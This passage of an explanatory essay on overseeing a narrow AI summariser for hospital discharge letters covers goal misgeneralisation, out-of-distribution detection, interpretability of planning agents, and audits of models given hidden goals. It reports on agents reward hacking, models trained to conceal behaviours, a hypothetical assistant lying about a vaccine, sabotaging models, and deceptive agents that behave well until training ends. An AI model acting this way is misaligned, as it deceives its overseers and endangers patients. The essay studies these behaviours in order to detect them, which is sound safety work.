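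The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount on every training level, so training favoured neither goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation.

To find out which goal the agent had learned, Langosco's group let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had also learned a wrong goal, but a different one. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

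More varied training helps a lot. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins placed throughout the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to teach the agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when training situations have too little variety. Suppose each situation gives a total reward between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible. If a share α of the training situations separates the wrong goal from the right one, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average. So if α ≤ ε, training may stop with the wrong goal in place. For example, if one letter in 1,000 mentions an allergy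 only on a later page, and the hospital accepts an average within 0.01 of the best, an agent that reads only first pages can pass.

Their remedy is to keep training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that reads only first pages would get more and more letters with the allergy on page nine. They prove that nearly solving this version of the training problem rules out goal misgeneralisation across all the situations available for training. In grid worlds, current methods of this kind did better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in those rare situations and that developers can create them. The hospital still needs a way to make the agent stop when it meets a kind of letter that nobody there thought to create.

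Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether developers could at least predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

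Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. But in one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it would be risky to assume that the same feature always matters most. Brown and Young also found that values from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. These are toy mazes, but the hospital's agent will have gone through several stages of training before it reads its first discharge letter, and some of what it learned in those stages could reappear when a letter is unfamiliar.

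### Four ways to measure unfamiliarity

A detector scores each situation, and the agent stops when the score crosses a threshold. The main methods differ in what they measure.

**Output confidence.** Suppose a network gives three possible actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Its top probability is 0.70, the margin between the top two is 0.50, and the entropy, −Σ p ln p, is about 0.80. At maximum uncertainty, all three actions would be equally likely, and these values would be 0.33, 0 and 1.10. These measures take little compute, but an agent can be confident and wrong, as the CoinRun agent may well have been when it ran past the coin. A summariser's probabilities for the next word can also be spread out just because several wordings are equally good.

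Deep SVDD, a common method, trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a central point c in activation space. It scores an input x by its distance from c, ‖φ(x) − c‖. If nearly all familiar letters land within 2 units of c and a new one lands 3 units across and 4 up, its distance is 5 and the detector flags it. The method depends on which differences φ captures. If φ maps children's and adults' letters to the same place, distance can't separate them.

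Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three reward models to choose which comparisons to collect, and the same measure can be used to stop the agent. Scores of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for a summary have the same average as 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2, but a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.82. Ideally, models trained on the same data should agree where the data determined the answer and disagree elsewhere. But they may all make the same mistake, particularly if they started from the same general model.

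A **prediction-error** alarm uses a network that learns to predict how the environment will change after each action, and depends on the gap between the prediction and what happens. This is suited to detecting when a robot's gripper has begun to slip. A discharge letter doesn't change while the agent works on it, so the nearest equivalent for the hospital is how low a probability a language model assigns to the letter's words.

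### What no detector can promise

Detectors train only on familiar examples. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, however many familiar examples it has.

Suppose none of the hospital's training letters mentions lithium, a psychiatric drug. If a few patients on the general wards take it and the sample happened to miss them, the agent should carry on when it sees the word. If only the psychiatric unit prescribes it, the agent should stop. The training letters are the same either way, so any rule the detector learns from them will be wrong in one case.

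The detector would need some further assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection is learnable if some minimum distance separates the two, but that a lack of overlap alone isn't enough. If there is such a distance and the familiar inputs all lie within a region of limited size, developers can work out in advance how many examples they need.

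That last condition modestly favours narrow tasks, since letters on one hospital's template are probably packed more closely together than the texts a general assistant reads. The minimum distance is more of a problem, because a letter about a new treatment may differ from a familiar one by a single drug name. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data and the usual tests have convenient properties, so good results on a public test may not carry over to the hospital.

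### When the alarm goes off

The agent can halt, take a fallback action that someone has judged safe in advance, or ask a person. For the hospital's summariser, halting means leaving the letter for a doctor. A fallback might be to copy the drug and allergy lists word for word and add a note that there is no summary.

Hubinger would train the agent to halt outside its training distribution, but the learned reward alone isn't enough for this. Suppose a doctor's summary is worth 1.0 and her time costs 0.2. The agent should hand the letter to her whenever it expects its own summary to be worth less than 0.8. If that expectation comes from the reward model, it is least reliable on the letters where the agent should stop. The hospital could instead train the agent to stop on letters that its doctors know are out of scope. Ordinary software could filter out many of those letters anyway by checking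 the patient's age, the ward and the template before the agent reads them.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the CoinRun agent would do better if it could ask an expert for help. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. When a detector raised an alarm, the expert chose the next move. For the detector, they compared five measures of output confidence with Deep SVDD over 1,000 levels.

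Asking for help always worked better than not asking. But with the confidence measures, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than using output confidence and about as well as Deep SVDD, probably because random requests often came before the agent had missed the coin.

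Trinh's group then trained policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, to see how much better a detector could do. One policy, which used the screen image, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Another used only the original agent's internal activations, and its requests had little to do with the coin. It asked near ledges, where the coin often was. The group concluded that the agent's activations probably don't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that reads only those activations could detect that the coin has moved.

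Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including video games and robot tasks. They penalised the agent for each step under an expert's control and let it take control back. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, was again surprisingly strong. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

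When they trained policies for deciding when to ask, using the test conditions directly as Trinh's group had, the policies that could use raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those limited to the agent's activations or outputs. So the hospital should probably give its detector the letter itself. That isn't sufficient either, because Deep SVDD on raw CoinRun images was barely better than output confidence. The reason may be that the coin takes up so few pixels. An allergy likewise takes up very few words in a letter, so the detector could miss it.

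Both studies used programs as experts. A tired doctor who gets a request without any explanation may be less help.

### Ten thousand letters

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar letters are rare. Suppose the hospital processes 10,000 letters, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar letters and 5% of the familiar ones. It misses 5 unfamiliar letters and stops the agent for 95 unfamiliar and 495 familiar ones, so only 16% of the 590 stops are for unfamiliar letters.

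Moving the threshold trades missed letters against false alarms. The other rows below assume that the detector's scores follow a bell curve for each group of letters, with the same spread:

| Unfamiliar letters caught | Missed | False alarms | Total stops | Share of stops that are truly unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 71 | 151 | 53% |
| 90 | 10 | 221 | 311 | 29% |
| 95 | 5 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
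| 99 | 1 | 1,660 | 1,759 | 6% |

At the earlier estimate of $25 for a doctor to write a summary, 590 stops cost about $14,750. Catching 99 letters instead of 95 adds 1,169 stops, or roughly $7,300 for each extra letter caught. That might be worth paying if a missed letter could kill someone. But at least five in six alarms are false, and doctors who stop taking them seriously may approve the agent's draft without reading the letter.

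Checking age, ward and template first would reduce the number of missed letters. If those checks remove 80 of the 100 unfamiliar letters and the detector works equally well on the other 20, the hospital misses one letter instead of five, with about the same number of stops. But the letters that get past simple checks are probably harder to detect.

The hospital can set the false-alarm rate from familiar letters alone, by putting the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed, but it can't measure the detection rate that way. Danesh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by training a deliberately weak agent on only some of the training tasks. They used the full agent as the expert and chose the threshold that worked best for that pair. The hospital could train an agent without any letters from the surgical wards, then count how many surgical letters the detector catches. This gives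 an estimate for one kind of unfamiliar letter, which may be easier to detect than the kinds that arrive next year.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Hubinger's rule treats halting as safe. This is nearly true for the summariser, because a doctor can write the summary instead. But if the summariser halts while writing a letter on a Friday evening, the family doctor could be unaware of a changed dose until Monday.

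Halting is less safe for agents that act. Suppose an agent that plans hospital discharges cancels a patient's old prescription, meets something unfamiliar, and halts before issuing the new one, so the patient goes home with no drugs. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane and an insulin pump that shuts off are more extreme examples. A developer can make some tasks safe to interrupt by having the agent prepare every change first and apply them all together, so that halting leaves everything as it was. This doesn't work for a pump, because the patient needs insulin whether or not the controller recognises the situation.

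Such a system needs a fallback, for example giving a fixed low dose and alerting the nurse. Somebody has to check that the fallback is also safe in unfamiliar situations, even though the halting rule was supposed to make that kind of check unnecessary. Checking one simple action should be easier than checking everything the agent might do. If there is no safe fallback and no person can respond in time, the task is a poor choice for this proposal.

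### Familiar letters that call for something new

A detector that examines only the agent's input can't detect a change in the world that leaves the input looking the same. Suppose a regulator recalls a common blood-pressure drug on Tuesday. Wednesday's letters look just like Monday's, but the family doctor now needs to know about the recalled drug before anything else.

Langosco and colleagues produced a milder case with a game in which the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test used the same kinds of objects and changed only their proportions, to twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

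*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that has learned to schedule its user's meetings in restaurants. When restaurant meetings become a health risk, it keeps booking them, and lies about how well a vaccine works to persuade the user to go. An out-of-distribution detector would miss the new risk because the request, "Please arrange a meeting", is still an ordinary one. It would also miss emergent misalignment that the agent shows only on letters like those in its training.

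With general language models, it is also unclear what the training distribution is. The hospital's model was probably trained on a great deal of text about children's medicine, so its confidence and activations may not mark a child's letter as unfamiliar. The hospital needs to know whether the letter resembles the smaller set of letters that its doctors' feedback covered. However, a language model is much more likely to represent the patient's age than the CoinRun agent was to represent the coin, and a detector trained on the right examples could use that representation.

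Recent evidence on whether language-model agents stop and ask when they should is discouraging. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 software and database tasks so that three to five necessary pieces of information in each were missing, vague or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated person for the correct information. When given all the information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for it, the best score was about 40% on the database tasks and only about 10% on the software tasks. The models mostly guessed confidently, though some asked many poorly targeted questions instead.

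This measures whether an agent notices missing information, which isn't the same as noticing an unfamiliar situation, and newer models may do better. But one result is relevant to where to put a detector. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. Many of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun. If the hospital's detector runs only when the letter arrives, it will miss problems of this kind, such as an instruction to continue a drug that the letter elsewhere says the patient has stopped.

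Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, using a reward for asking relevant questions and covering all the gaps. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one kind of task helped with the other. The researchers had created every gap, so they knew when a question was justified. The hospital could do the same with old letters, by deleting a dose or swapping two patients' allergies and rewarding the agent for stopping.

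## Inspecting the trained agent

The hospital now has an agent whose summaries its doctors like, and several earlier copies to compare it with. The doctors can't tell from the summaries alone why it writes good ones, so in Hubinger's procedure a person examines the agent's internals to answer three questions.

| Question | What a test would need | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Which goal does the agent pursue? | A reading of what it treats as success, which the inspector confirms by changing something and watching the behaviour | Partial tests on small game agents, and on language models in which researchers planted a goal |
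| Does it plan beyond the current episode? | A way to read its plans and see where they stop | Tests that read plans within an episode of one puzzle game, but apparently none for plans that go past the end |
| Does it behave well only because it is in training? | A sign inside the network that separates sincere good behaviour from pretence | No working test |

### What a game agent responds to

The clearest interpretations of trained agents come from small ones. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent that played CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco's agents later ran past the coin. The network receives one small image at a time and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value that estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin. The researchers asked which objects on the screen raised or lowered that value.

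Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much each activation in one hidden layer contributed to the value. This method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels, averages the value's sensitivity to each one along the way, and multiplies each average by the activation's actual level. Suppose the value is a₁ × a₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, so the value is 6. The average sensitivities are 1.5 and 1, so each contribution is 3 and they add up to 6. Multiplying each activation by the sensitivity at the actual levels can overcount. In this example those sensitivities are 3 and 2, so each contribution would be 6 and they would add up to 12.

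The researchers then combined the activations into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the screens where it was strongest. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left. The labels helped explain some of the agent's errors. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

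To check the labels, the researchers edited the network so that later layers ignored the buzzsaw feature. The original agent failed 0.37% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, and the edited one failed 12.76%. Its other failures didn't measurably increase. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must still have detected many of them in some other way. Further edits never made it more than about half blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other skills. Similarly, an inspector who finds a feature that causes a bad habit may have found only part of the cause.

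Attribution also can't separate things that always occur together. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall, and the network's value should rise by 2 points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. Somebody has to move the coin to find out which one the agent is after. The hospital's inspectors would have to run the same kind of test on letters, for example by moving the allergy from the first page to the last.

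### Narrow training may make an agent harder to read

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could find interpretable features only because CoinRun generates its levels at random. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that such features tend to arise if and only if the training situations are varied enough at the relevant level of detail. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise them without learning a general feature for buzzsaws.

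They trained two agents on each of several numbers of levels, and two researchers rated how interpretable each agent's features were. The averages are:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

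If it is right, it creates a problem for Hubinger's proposal, because a narrow task gives the inspector less to establish but may also produce a network that is harder to read. How readable the network is probably depends on which parts of the task vary. The hospital's letters differ a great deal in diagnoses and drugs, so the agent may learn readable features for those, but they all use one template, so its knowledge of the template may consist of memorised shortcuts. Starting from a general language model avoids some of this problem, because the model has already learned from varied text.

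### Reading a plan in Sokoban

A list of the objects an agent responds to doesn't show what it intends to do. The best evidence about an agent's intentions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that nobody had designed to plan. Its network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board in each of its three layers. The researchers trained probes to predict from those numbers whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe has only 160 weights, too few to compute a solution itself. Probes of the same kind did far worse when given the board instead of the agent's activations, so the information was coming from the agent.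 The predictions usually formed connected routes across the board from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

A probe can read information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the apparent plan would change the behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent itself took the long route 98.8% of the time, and it pushed a box along the long one 80.6% of the time. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

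Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 of its channels, each of which holds one number per square, and found that they could read the plan directly, without probes. A high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it.

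Taufeeque and colleagues' direct readings also gave better control than probes did. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes from earlier work. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe that predicts well may therefore be a poor guide to what drives the agent.

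The researchers also compared what the agent values with what its training rewarded. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a longer route should look worse, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because plans grow a few squares at a time, and the shorter one reaches its target first. The researchers used this knowledge to get the agent to choose the longer of two routes.

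Hubinger and others introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in 2019 for a trained network that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues say their agent shows that such networks exist. Whether or not the label fits, their work comes close to what Hubinger's inspector would have to do. They read the agent's plan, found that its values differed from the training reward, and used the difference to change its behaviour.

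But the difference was harmless, and the network was unusually easy to read. Its activations contain a map of the board, so a plan appears as a path on that map. A language model has no such map of the summary it is about to write. An earlier paper on the same kind of agent, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), proposes the agent as a test case that might help other researchers learn to identify a model's goal directly. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

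### Looking for the end of the plan

The Sokoban work shows that inspectors can detect when an agent is planning ahead, which gives a test that could rule out per-step myopia in a simple network. But Hubinger needs inspectors to show that an agent is myopic, meaning that no plan extends past a certain point, and this takes a nearly complete account of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of their 96 channels. When they disrupted the stored contents of the 37 channels outside the plan, including those 21, the agent still solved 10.5% fewer levels, compared with 57.6% fewer when they disrupted the 59 path channels.

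The Sokoban network also keeps later moves in separate long-term channels. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second move stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, so that it doesn't interfere with the first. An inspector who looked only for what was driving the current move could miss the later one. A plan for after training might be stored in a similar way, with no effect on behaviour until it was needed.

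Probes face a more basic difficulty. To train their probes, Bush and colleagues had to watch each episode to the end and label every square with what the agent eventually did there. If an agent planned to do something only after training, there would be no examples of it to label during training.

The hospital could create some examples by training a few agents on pairs of letters, with a reward that favours a worse first summary when it leads to a better second one. It could mix these with agents trained on single letters and see whether its inspectors could tell them apart. If they couldn't, their judgement that the real agent was myopic would be very weak evidence. Telling them apart would show that the inspectors can recognise one kind of planning, which the developers had put there on purpose.

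### Hidden goals that researchers planted

For language models, most of the evidence comes from auditing games. One team trains a model to have a known fault and hide it, and auditors who don't know the fault try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of these games in 2025 with a model that had a hidden goal connected with reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

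That result is encouraging, but it comes from four teams and one model. People can't play the same game twice, since they know the answer after the first attempt, and there are few expert auditors to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to get round this by having language models do the auditing. Its investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent suspected from the target's internals that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking it questions.

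A single run of the investigator succeeded 13% of the time on the game the human teams had played. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would give about a 43% chance that at least one was right, but somebody would still have to recognise which one.

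Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the success rates may be too high.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only appears to solve an impossible problem. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model, in one of two ways, not to admit its behaviour. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with the target, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success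 if any guess was right.

| Auditor's extra tool | Uses the target's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, from prompts that a helper model writes | No | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Auditor's side supplies the first words of the answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing agent had already held | No | 30.9% |
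| Activations pushed in an "honest" direction | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools work without looking inside the model. The five tools that do look inside raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. On models with the stronger training, they made the auditor slightly less successful than chat alone.

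Models steered along the "honest" direction often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those. This is a reason to doubt that steering along a single direction can make a model sincere.

Looking inside the model sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another network's activations in words, it succeeded in 14, although supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper, led to success in 15.

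In other cases the auditor had the evidence but couldn't use it. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems, and the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output format of programming contests. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested whether the model faked solutions. A person who knew the task might have done better. The hospital's inspector knows what a dishonest discharge summary could look like, so she has fewer possibilities to consider than an auditor of a general chatbot.

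She also has two things that Sheshadri's auditor lacked: the training data and the original model. But the hospital's agent learns from examples and scores, which makes it more like the models trained on conversations, and those were harder to audit than the ones trained on documents. When the conversation-trained models had the stronger training against admissions, the auditor's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody will have trained the hospital's agent to keep secrets, so its faults may be easier to find than those models' were.

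### What fine-tuning leaves in the activations

An inspector who has the original model can look for what training has changed. She can give both models the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and study the difference. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in such differences. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent able to compare activations before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the training much more accurately than one that could only question the model.

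This may not work as well elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose test models are also narrow fine-tunes, point out that such fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerges gradually from broad training may be spread much more thinly across those representations.

The hospital's agent is a narrow fine-tune, but an unwanted goal in it may be harder to find than what the auditor was looking for in Minder's experiments, which was the training material. At the hospital, the main trace would presumably point to discharge letters, which everybody already knows about. An unwanted goal would be a by-product of the training, and its trace could be much fainter.

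Comparing the agent with an earlier copy of itself would probably be more useful. The inspector could take the copy trained only to imitate the doctors' summaries and subtract its activations from those of the final agent. What both copies learned about discharge letters would mostly cancel, and the remainder should reflect what the agent learned from the reward model, including any exploits. This is a reasonable guess, which the hospital could test by training an agent against a reward with a known length bias and checking whether the inspector can find the bias.

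### Recovering a reward from the agent

Another approach is to work backwards from the agent's behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Solving the earlier formula for the best possible agent under a KL penalty of strength λ gives

r = λ ln(p_agent / p_start) + a constant for each letter

In the earlier padding example, training with a λ of 0.5 multiplied the odds of a padded summary by 2.7. An inspector could infer from that change alone that the agent behaves as if padding were worth 0.5 × ln 2.7, or about 0.5.

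Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, turn this into a procedure that needs only samples of the two models' writing. They put one response from the trained agent among several from the starting model and train a new network to score them all. The probability that it gives to response i being the agent's is

e^(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ)

where R is the network's score. If the agent's response scores 2 and three others score 0, that probability is 0.71. Training raises the probability on the right answer, and the scores become an estimate of the reward.

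A sparse autoencoder then splits the estimated reward into features. To find the features connected with reward hacking, the researchers take known examples of hacked responses and check which features contribute much more than usual to their scores. For instance, if a feature normally contributes 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and contributes 0.30 on the hacked examples, it is four standard deviations above normal, which exceeds their threshold of two.

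Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking, including excessive length and excessive caution, and report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered reward and the true one. New agents trained on the recovered reward performed about as well as the originals, winning between 48% and 52% of their comparisons.

The hospital could use this method to check whether the agent learned the preferences in the reward model. If the recovered reward is higher for reassuring phrases but the reward model's scores aren't, the agent has picked up a preference it wasn't rewarded for. But the method can't confirm that the agent has one particular goal because, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Their diagnosis also starts from examples of reward hacking that somebody has already found.

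The autoencoder also analyses only the new network, not the agent itself. If the agent were writing good summaries only to get through training, the recovered reward would still favour good summaries. The method would also miss anything the agent shared with its starting model, because it explains only the difference between them.

### Help from a model

Hubinger assumed that a person would inspect a narrow agent without help from a model. That assumption looks out of date now that the auditing agents exist. They provide some of what was lost when the narrow proposal left out Leike's trained assistants, without the hospital having to train anything itself.

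In return, the hospital has to rely on a general-purpose model that it can't inspect. How much this matters depends on what the auditor reports. If it reports that the agent leaves out allergies when a letter is long, a doctor can check this with twenty long letters. If it reports no problems, the doctor has no such check, and the auditor could have missed something or failed to mention it.

Developers already use these agents on real products. Anthropic used its investigator and a second agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, on Claude Opus 4. Some of the second agent's findings went into the system card, the developer's published report on a new model. In tests, this agent found 7 out of 10 planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious-looking conversations for a person to read. A third agent writes tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs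 those tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. This third agent seems the most immediately useful of the three for a hospital whose doctors can list the faults they fear.

### How much a clean inspection is worth

None of this tests for deception. The planted behaviours show up in a model's answers if the auditor finds the right question, and the most successful tools generate many different questions. A deceptive agent might give good answers to every question until it had reason to believe that training was over. The inspector would then have to depend on the internal tools, which did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests.

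The reply is that a tool doesn't have to be reliable to be worth using. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden goal, and that its audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result should lower that chance, by an amount that depends on how often the audit finds a hidden goal when there is one:

| If the audit finds this share of hidden goals | Where such a rate occurred in *AuditBench* | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
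|---|---|---|
| 22% | Hardest group of models, average of all tools | 8.0% |
| 58% | All models, best tool | 4.5% |
| 87% | Easiest group of models, best tool | 1.5% |

These reductions are real, and the last is large. But the rates are for planted behaviours that the right question can bring out. For a goal that never affects the agent's answers during training, the rate could be close to zero, in which case a clean result would leave the chance at about 10%. Repeating the audit wouldn't help much, because the same tools would tend to miss the same things.

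The success rates in *AuditBench* don't measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the auditor always had to make ten guesses. If the auditor finds 58% of hidden goals but also flags 20% of agents without one, then with the same 10% prior chance of a hidden goal, only about 24% of its alarms would be correct. The hospital should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

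A fairer trial would include models that behave normally. Anthropic designed one for its own pre-release audit, in which a person working with an auditing agent has to identify which of five models engage in sabotage. Three of them delete data, break code or give unhelpful answers when used inside the company, but generally not elsewhere. The other two are ordinary. The three sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they do, so the trial covers only basic cases. It is also small, so someone who knew there were three would have a one in ten chance of guessing them all correctly.

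The hospital could run the same kind of trial on a larger scale, since small changes to a summariser cost little. It might train twenty copies, give ten of them a fault, such as dropping allergies from letters signed by one particular doctor, and ask its inspectors to sort the faulty copies from the sound ones. It would then have its own detection and false-alarm rates for the calculation, at least for faults its developers had thought of.

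## Acting on what the inspection finds

Suppose the inspectors discover that the hospital's agent leaves out allergies when a letter is long. Under Hubinger's proposal, the developers can either discard the agent and train another, or use the finding as a training signal so that the existing agent learns to include the allergies. Discarding the agent wastes more work but does less to undermine the next inspection.

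### Throwing the agent away

Hubinger takes the word "mulligan" from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. In golf, a mulligan is a free second attempt after a bad shot. A second attempt at training helps only if it is likely to go better and the inspection can distinguish good agents from bad ones.

Suppose 20% of the hospital's training runs produce a bad agent, and the inspection fails 80% of bad agents and 10% of good ones. Out of 100 agents, 4 of the 20 bad ones and 72 of the 80 good ones pass, so about 5% of the agents that pass are bad. The hospital needs 1.3 runs on average to get an agent that passes, so the inspection cuts the risk from 20% to 5% but requires about a third more training.

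The same inspection does much worse when bad runs are common:

| Runs that produce a bad agent | Average runs until one passes | Chance that the agent that passes is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 80% | 2.9 | 47% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 100% |

In the last row, something in the setup makes every agent bad. The inspection still catches four out of five, but a hospital that retrains until an agent passes will release a bad one, after five runs on average.

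The hospital doesn't know which row it is in, but failed inspections are evidence. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that its setup is sound, with 5% of runs going wrong, and a 10% chance that it is faulty, with every run going wrong. One failed inspection raises the chance of a faulty setup to 40%, and a second raises it to 80%. If the third agent then passes, there is still a 48% chance that it is bad. If the first agent had passed, the chance that it was bad would have been only about 4%. The hospital should therefore record how many agents failed before the one it wants to use.

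These figures assume that the inspection is good at finding the fault. For deception, the detection rate could be close to zero. If the inspection failed only 5% of bad agents and 10% of good ones, an agent that passed would have about a 21% chance of being bad, slightly higher than without an inspection.

### Finding the cause first

The developers therefore need to know why an agent failed before they train another. The saved copies help here, because they show when the fault appeared. The developers can also give the reward model pairs of summaries with and without the fault:

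| When the fault appears | How the reward model scores it | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, in the copy that only imitated doctors | High or low | The doctors' example summaries, or the general model | Correct the examples, or start from a different model |
| During reinforcement learning | High | The reward model | Collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and inspect it again |
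| During reinforcement learning | Low | A rule that happened to work on the training letters | Add letters on which the rule fails |

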